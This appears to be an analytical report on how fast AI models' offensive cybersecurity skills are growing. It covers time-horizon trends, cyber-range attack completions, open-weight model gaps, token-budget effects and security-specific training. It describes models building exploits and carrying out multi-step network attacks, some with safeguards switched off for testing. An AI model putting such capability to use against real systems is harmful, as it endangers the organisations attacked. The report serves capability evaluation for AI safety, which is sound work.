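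Third, researchers plot the horizons of the best models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. If the horizon rises from 10 to 80 minutes in 15 months, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is 5 months. With a doubling time of T months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year.

The method works only if the time a task takes a human is a good guide to how difficult it is for a model. METR found that human time strongly predicted models' success on software tasks. Studies also use different success thresholds, but if the slope a is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both have the same doubling time.

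### Two studies of hacking tasks

In mid-2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied the method to offensive security, using 552 tasks from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human time | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench (terminal commands) | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Estimates |
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
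| InterCode-CTF (beginners' capture-the-flag) | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | Estimates made with AI help |
| NYU CTF Bench (university contests) | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | Estimates made with AI help |
| Cybench (global contests) | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | Mostly the first team to solve the task |

The 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months across seven leading models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models reached about 6 minutes, a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software.

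Peters suggests two explanations for that gap. Elite contest teams probably work faster than the programmers METR timed, which would make every hacking horizon look shorter. Hacking may also be less forgiving than programming, because one wrong step can ruin an attempt and give little feedback.

The trend was based on limited data. It included no model released between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because developers had withdrawn many older models. Each model attempted each task once. Peters also assumed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would score zero on every capture-the-flag task.

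In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) announced plans for a larger study to fix some of these problems. The plans included several runs per task, time estimates from a security professional and two more benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which use flaws in real software. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, published its study in 2026. The firm used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI lists NL2Bash and InterCode-CTF among the benchmarks that Lyptus Research ran.

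The 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. It grew about 360-fold, from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Both of these newer models were above both trend lines, according to 4o4-ai, a site that summarises the newsletter Import AI.

The two studies' results differ sharply for the years since 2019. If Peters's 5-month doubling time had held since GPT-2's release, GPT-2's horizon would have been about 0.03 seconds, far shorter than any of the tasks. Combining the two sets of results would also give an odd trend, with the horizon rising from six minutes in June 2025 to three hours in February 2026, or almost five doublings in eight months. The studies probably used different tasks and different human completion times, so their horizons are not on the same scale. Those choices can evidently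 change a long-run doubling time by a factor of two.

### Whether hacking and software have different rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, covering skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimated times for the rest. Each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task.

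AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports horizons at 80% reliability, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. It calculated from METR's results that the horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period, also at 80% reliability.

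| Skill and source | Period | Reliability | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3-fold |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Software, METR | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | About 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
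| Hacking, AISI | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Software, METR | Late 2024 to early 2026 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same reliability level and cover almost the same period. Taken at face value, they show that software skill grew slightly faster than offensive skill.

The difference between AISI's and METR's growth rates is too small to trust. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. METR's 7.2-fold growth falls inside that range. The range understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for errors in how long the tasks take humans or for a different choice of tasks. AISI's estimate had also fallen by about 40% in three months, from 8 months in November 2025.

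Over the 17 months from September 2024 to February 2026, a doubling time of 4.2 months gives 16-fold growth and one of 4.7 months gives 12-fold growth. Telling these two rates apart would require measuring horizons with an error well under a third. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the software horizon of Opus 4.6.

The results therefore fit equal growth or modestly faster growth in either skill. They are harder to reconcile with a large difference, such as hacking horizons doubling every two months while software horizons double every four.

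Cotra, who works at METR, estimates that Opus 4.6 has a 50% software horizon of about 12 hours, while Lyptus Research estimates its hacking horizon at 3.2 hours. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that puts hacking about eight months behind software, although the wide interval means the lag could be anywhere from 3 to 18 months. Part of the gap probably comes from Lyptus Research's limit of two million tokens per task. A steady lag is compatible with equal growth rates.

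### Errors in human times

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time when the percentage error varies with task length. If experts overestimate every task by a factor of two, all the horizons double, but the slope of the trend stays the same.

AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human baselines for them, so its time estimates for long tasks could be wrong. Suppose its times are right for 15-minute tasks, but its 8-hour tasks really take an expert 4 hours. A model series that appeared to go from 15 minutes to 8 hours, or five doublings, would then have gone through only four, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 5.9 months.

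METR's software trend has had a more thorough check. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put a 4.2-month estimate between about 3.8 and 4.6 months. The horizons were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and the estimated doubling time wrong.

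Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

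If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a model series could cross that range quickly without much gain in ability. Models seem to have crossed it earlier in software, where METR's 50% horizon was already about an hour when Peters measured one of 6 minutes for hacking. Doubling times could therefore be equal over the same months even if ability grew more in one field than in the other.

### The jump in April 2026

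Two models released in April 2026 did better at hacking than the earlier trends predicted. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the Cyber ECI trend, a straight line through results since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a 7-month lead would correspond to a horizon 2.8 times as long as expected, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.8 times.

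Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's cyber ranges. CyScenarioBench, on which models carry out whole operations, also left room for improvement. Mythos Preview completed 29% of runs, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for Gemini 3 Pro. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, reached 37%, a gain of 8 points compared with Mythos Preview's 12-point lead over Opus 4.8.

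AISI also found a jump in separate tests but could not measure its size. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the longest tasks in the collection, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the collection had no tasks hard enough to show where the models would start to fail. AISI concluded that both models had substantially exceeded its trend, but said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of faster growth.

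Software skill seems to have risen above its trend at the same time. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's results, the software doubling time fell from 4.2 to 4.0 months, which raises yearly growth from 7.2-fold to 8-fold. But one extra model has a limited effect on a fitted line, and METR's tasks were nearly saturated too, so we can't tell from this change whether the software jump was as large as the one in hacking.

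The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both April models on the same benchmarks. The table uses the scores from its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The last column divides Mythos Preview's ratio of successes to failures by GPT-5.5's, so a value above 1 means Mythos Preview did better.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
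| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 57.2% | 40.7% | 1.9 |
| CTF-Archive | Capture-the-flag tasks | 65.6% | 70.5% | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 89.6% | 81.0% | 2.0 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 80.1% | 78.0% | 1.1 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 83.0% | 79.0% | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science questions | 92.9% | 95.5% | 0.6 |

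Only the differences on ExploitBench and SWE-Bench Verified are clearly larger than the measurement error. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is about twice its lead on SWE-Bench Verified in percentage points, but the two leads are about equal in odds. Its advantage was therefore not unique to security, nor did it extend to all security tasks. The comparison can't show how far each model was above the general trend, because both came out in the same month.

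The case for a jump in skill is strongest for building exploits. For hacking as a whole, the interval of 3 to 13 months is wide enough to include a fairly ordinary lead. It is less clear whether skill at finding vulnerabilities also jumped.

### Scores since April

By late October 2026, two newer models had passed Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

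| Model | Date | Cyber ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 171 |

The best score rose by 6 points in the about six months from Mythos Preview to the October leaders. That is 12 points a year, close to the general index's 14. Measured from GPT-5.4, the best score rose by 14 points in about seven months, or 24 a year. Almost all of the difference between the two rates comes from the jump in April, after which growth seems to have returned to its usual pace.

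Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the general index, so they did only slightly better on security tests than their general scores would predict. At 14 points a year, a difference of 2 points is less than two months of progress. Mantell and Stewart warn that some Cyber ECI scores are based on only a few tests. The index also can't be used to detect long-run differences in growth.

General scores can also jump. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index in November 2026. The earlier trend passed 154 in November 2025 and rose by 14 points a year, so it would have reached 168 by then. Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend, which is within the interval for Mythos Preview's lead in security. A single model ahead of its trend is weak evidence that one skill has permanently started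 to grow faster than another.

METR updated its software measurements in the same month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI models, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

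That contrast may help explain why hacking skill has kept up with software skill. Hacking, like mathematics, suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the results, for example by testing whether an exploit works or whether a model has retrieved the hidden string. Models could improve more slowly at security work that depends on judgement, such as deciding which weaknesses matter most to an organisation.

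### Completed attacks on cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A newer version then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

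AISI doesn't use the ranges to estimate time horizons. One range is far too little to fit a curve, so a 60% success rate on a 20-hour attack doesn't establish a 50% horizon of about 20 hours. These runs also allowed 40 times as many tokens as AISI's shorter tasks.

Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no planted route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

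| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of the time the other model took.

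The test was easier than a real attack. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the results don't describe what the public can do with the model. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

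A jump from no successes to complete success is weak evidence of how fast models improved, because moderate gains on each of many steps can produce the same jump. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been close to solving the range or far from it. But AISI did underestimate how soon a model would solve it. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

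### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are another way to compare hacking skill with general ability. If the two grow together in every model, an open-weight model should be the same number of months behind the best closed models in both. Researchers measure this gap by finding the closed model with similar results and comparing release dates.

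CAISI made the cleanest comparison, because it measured how far one model lagged both overall and in hacking. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of four months. But it scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in at least one kind of software work.

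AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also matches GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only with the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. The table adds results for other models:

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What the evaluator measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
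| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model at the time. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind in general ability. V4-Pro seems less far behind on short hacking tasks than in general ability, but this comparison combines results from two evaluators that used different tests.

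The differences of two or three months are imprecise. Leading models are released at intervals, so a small change in an open-weight model's score can match it with a closed model released months earlier or later. CAISI's measure of hacking also uses only a few benchmarks.

The hacking gap between open-weight and closed models has not moved in one direction. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months for early 2026. Barry's estimate for GLM-5.3 in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months. The gap may have widened again after the April jump, or the estimate may differ only because the Cyber ECI uses different tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the Cyber ECI, still below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed another open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July and also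 found it significantly behind the newest closed models in hacking.

A model behind the frontier can still produce working attacks. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in an offline test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at about $1,000 each. The model did not succeed against Chrome in the same test.

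## How much comes from spending more when the model is run

Testers can raise a model's security score without further training by giving the model more tokens, allowing it more attempts, or improving the scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and memory. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus Research study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

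### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt (its pass@1). The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success (its pass@10) is about 65%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts at each task still give 10%. Models also get stuck on the same answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers per run and told them whether each one was correct. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, 99% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, and almost none because it ran out of tokens.

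The same AISI team compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same number of tokens in total. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the success rate from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 66% to 72% on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Newer models tended to gain less from the split. The team did not make this comparison for hacking tasks.

More attempts also cost more. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, so a $10 attempt with a 10% chance of success gives an expected cost of $100. METR (2026) includes this measure in a review of ways to score AI agents. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, writes in *When Success Rates Mislead* that attacks costing $100 or even $1,000 are still affordable for people who previously lacked the skill to carry out complex attacks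 at scale. The company considers expected cost the right measure for these attackers, but not for some others, such as a state-backed group targeting one specific live system.

### Seven models on two cyber ranges

The best evidence for separating the effect of better models from that of larger budgets comes from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI measured how many steps each model completed at different token budgets.

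Progress rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens, with no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds averages for two models at the higher budget:

| Model | Release | Average steps, 10 million tokens | Average steps, up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
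| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | 22 |

At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, new models released over 18 months added 8.1 steps. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens added about 6 more, or nearly 2 for each doubling. Moving from GPT-4o at the lower budget to Opus 4.6 at the higher one therefore added about 14 steps, more than 40% of them due to the budget. GPT-4o would probably have gained less from the extra tokens than Opus 4.6 did, so the budget's share would be smaller if the budget were raised before the model was changed.

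Mythos Preview completed 6 more steps than Opus 4.6 at the same budget, about as many as Opus 4.6 gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. The difference between the models reflects everything that changed between releases, so it doesn't show the effect of training data alone.

The average number of steps completed is also an uneven measure, because some steps take much longer than others. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps represented only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated a human expert would need for all 32. AISI later raised that estimate to 20 hours. The averages for most models come from 5 to 15 runs. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

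The straight line doesn't continue indefinitely. In later data, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview had almost stopped improving on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

Extra tokens at run time can make up for less training, but only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the best models at different levels of training compute. On graduate science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models trained with ten times as much compute reached with 111,300. By these figures, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens, though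 the article gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. At every level of training compute, scores eventually plateaued as models used more tokens. The comparison included no security benchmark.

### Larger budgets for shorter hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented joint work with Irregular on self-contained hacking tasks. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on its own private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Both shortened the record of earlier work as it grew, so that the models could keep working past the limit on how much text they can take in at once.

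Larger token budgets raised the scores of both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow.

The success rate AISI measured rose by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget, so further gains soon require very large budgets. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

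The runs in the study were still cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's cost from under $1 for easier tasks to nearly $100 for some of the hardest. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because very short attempts almost never worked. It then rose, because the extra budget mostly prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

The study used too few attempts to measure success rates precisely, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the scaffold. Extra tokens also don't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, but that a much larger budget hardly raised its success rate. A model that runs out of tokens may be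 unable to solve the task even with more. The benefit also depends on the type of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra spending improved Cybench scores but brought no meaningful gain on a defensive benchmark.

### Better tools

In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular reports that success on its hardest private tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and tools. But it changed the scaffold as well as the models over that period, so the trend can't show how much each factor contributed.

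A better scaffold can also save tokens. The agent in *CyberEvolver* (2026) keeps a memory of earlier attempts and reuses skills that worked. In some tests it solved more challenges than an agent without these features and used fewer tokens in total. The same model can therefore score differently in two evaluations with the same token limit if their scaffolds differ.

### How a token cap changes the trend

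AISI's estimate that hacking horizons double every 4.7 months comes from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their horizons.

A token cap lowers performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, compares the time a task takes a human with the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the number of tokens needed grew as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that took a human ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

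Newer models can attempt longer tasks, so a token cap limits them more. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. According to The Decoder's report on AISI's findings, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and every 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

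The choice of budget can make growth look slower or faster than it is. Suppose an older model has a horizon of 30 minutes with a small budget and 1 hour with a large one, while a newer model has horizons of 2 and 14 hours:

| Budget | Older model | Newer model | Apparent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small for both | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 4-fold |
| Large for both | 1 hour | 14 hours | 14-fold |
| Small for the older model, large for the newer one | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 28-fold |

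The small cap hides most of the newer model's advantage. Raising the budget between tests exaggerates it, because the benefit of extra tokens then looks like progress between models. This can happen when researchers combine results from different years. In Peters's 2025 study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, models had only 15 tool calls per task in one of the benchmarks. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model built for security work, similarly says that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model.

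Even a fixed token cap can exaggerate growth. If an older model needs 4 million tokens for a task and a newer one needs 2 million, only the newer one succeeds under a cap of 2.5 million, although both can solve the task with enough tokens. AISI's results suggest that this effect is smaller than the growth the cap hides on long tasks, since the trend was steeper with a higher cap.

The cap also affects the comparison between hacking and software. In its original study of software tasks, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off, while AISI deliberately kept its token budget for hacking tasks low. Hacking ability may therefore be growing faster than software ability, even though their measured doubling times are similar. If the hacking trend were 60% steeper, its doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9. This is only an illustration, because the 60% comes from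 a later set of models than the 4.7 months, and nobody has remeasured the software trend in the same way.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running models may rise. Models may use more compute on the same task, or they may take on longer tasks that would also have cost more to give to a person. Only the first makes a model more expensive relative to human work.

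### Whether software tasks respond in the same way

Software tasks also benefit from more tokens. AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On MirrorCode, Epoch AI's test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

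At higher token budgets, extra tokens helped more on TerminalBench than on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 percentage points on TerminalBench, while going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. Those gains work out to about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens on TerminalBench and about 1 on SWE-Bench Pro. All ten models tested on hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

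The same paper allows a rough comparison of how newer models differ from older ones:

| Measure | Hacking tasks | TerminalBench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Largest budget per run, in tokens | 50 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Correlation between release date and gain per tenfold increase in tokens (Kendall's tau) | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Estimated rise in the share of tasks solved at least twice, oldest to newest model | 49 points | 25 points | 4 points |
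| Estimated tokens the newest model generates compared with the oldest, on tasks all models solved | 40% | 61% | 78% |

On each measure, newer models improved most on hacking tasks and least on SWE-Bench Pro. But AISI collected the hacking data separately, and only four models appear in both sets. The hacking set also includes Mythos Preview, which did unusually well at hacking but which the team did not test on the software benchmarks. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and extra tokens help little on a benchmark where models already solve most of the tasks they can.

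No one has tested the same models, with the same budgets and scaffold, on hacking and software tasks that take human experts about the same time. The larger gains on hacking tasks could therefore come from the choice of models and benchmarks rather than from anything specific to hacking.

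## What training on security data adds

A model may get better at security because its general ability improves, or it may need training on security data. If general training is enough, security skill will rise with general ability even when no developer aims for it, and leaving security data out of training will do little to limit it.

### Pretraining measured as task data

General and specialised training are easier to compare when both have the same unit. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found such a unit for programming. They pretrained models on ordinary text, fine-tuned them on code in the Python language, and worked out how much extra Python an untrained model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. This amount, the effective data transferred, followed a power law:

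D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters without embeddings. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. The paper's own illustration of this case puts it at about 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide to any single model. Changing one thing at a time gives:

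| Parameters | Python for fine-tuning | Pretraining data | Effective data transferred | Multiple of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 300,000 characters | Text | 142 million | 475 |
| 400 million | 300,000 characters | Text | 341 million | 1,140 |
| 40 million | 3 million characters | Text | 215 million | 72 |
| 40 million | 300,000 characters | Half text, half code in other languages | 546 million | 1,820 |

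Pretraining helps most when the model is large and task data is scarce. With a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving. Working exploits are also scarce, so general pretraining may matter a lot for exploit building. Related data helps more than unrelated data, as the last row shows, but Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on Python still improved performance on Python much more than training on other programming languages did.

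Pretraining can also hurt performance. Models with a million parameters, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, did worse when they had been pretrained than when they started from scratch.

The formula applies only when task data is scarce, and Hernandez and colleagues tested it only on Python and only for predicting text. They did not know whether it would hold for reinforcement learning. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different equation, so it can't confirm their exponents:

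L = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E.

Here p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the floor. With unlimited pretraining data, the term with p falls to zero, but the transfer gap, G, remains. Suppose A × p^(−α) and G are both 0.5, and β is 0.2. Either unlimited pretraining data or 32 times as much fine-tuning data would then halve the loss above the floor. If G were zero, pretraining alone could bring the loss down to the floor. Measuring G for exploit code would show how much security data a well-trained general model still needs.

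### Models trained on security text

Several teams have trained existing models further on security material and compared them with the originals. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, from the networking company Cisco. The team collected 4 tebibytes of raw web content and kept about 0.6% of it, or 5.1 billion tokens. For *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained on 11.8 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, and then on 266,000 generated conversations about security, along with general examples of following instructions. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM's CyberPal 2.0, which was fine-tuned on questions and answers without further pretraining.

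The table gives average accuracy on each team's own choice of security tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable:

| Specialised model | Starting model | Tests | Before | After | Larger or newer general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 70.9% | 73.8% | Llama 3.1 70B: 78.4% |
| RedSage-8B-Ins | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 75.7% | 81.3% | Qwen3-32B: 82.3%; GPT-5: 86.3% |
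| CyberPal 2.0 8B | Qwen3-8B | 9 | 65.9% | 80.4% | gpt-oss-120B: 74.2% |

Security data raised the average in every case, but in the first two rows a larger general model did better still. The averages also hide large differences between tests. CTIBench-RCM asks a model to match the description of a software flaw to an entry in a standard catalogue of weaknesses, while CyberMetric tests broad security knowledge:

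| Test and specialised model | Before | After | General model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM, Foundation-Sec-8B | 63% | 72% | Llama 3.1 70B: 71% |
| CTIBench-RCM, RedSage-8B-Ins | 54% | 77% | GPT-5: 74% |
| CTIBench-RCM, CyberPal 2.0 8B | 63% | 86% | gpt-oss-120B: 80% |
| CyberMetric, Foundation-Sec-8B | 85% | 85% | Llama 3.1 70B: 92% |
| CyberMetric, RedSage-8B-Ins | 89% | 90% | GPT-5: 96% |
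| CyberMetric, CyberPal 2.0 8B | 88% | 90% | gpt-oss-120B: 93% |

A small model trained on security data beat much larger general models on the catalogue task. The same training added at most 1.4 points on broad knowledge, where the larger models stayed ahead. General pretraining text probably covers the basics of security well but contains too little about how the catalogue classifies flaws.

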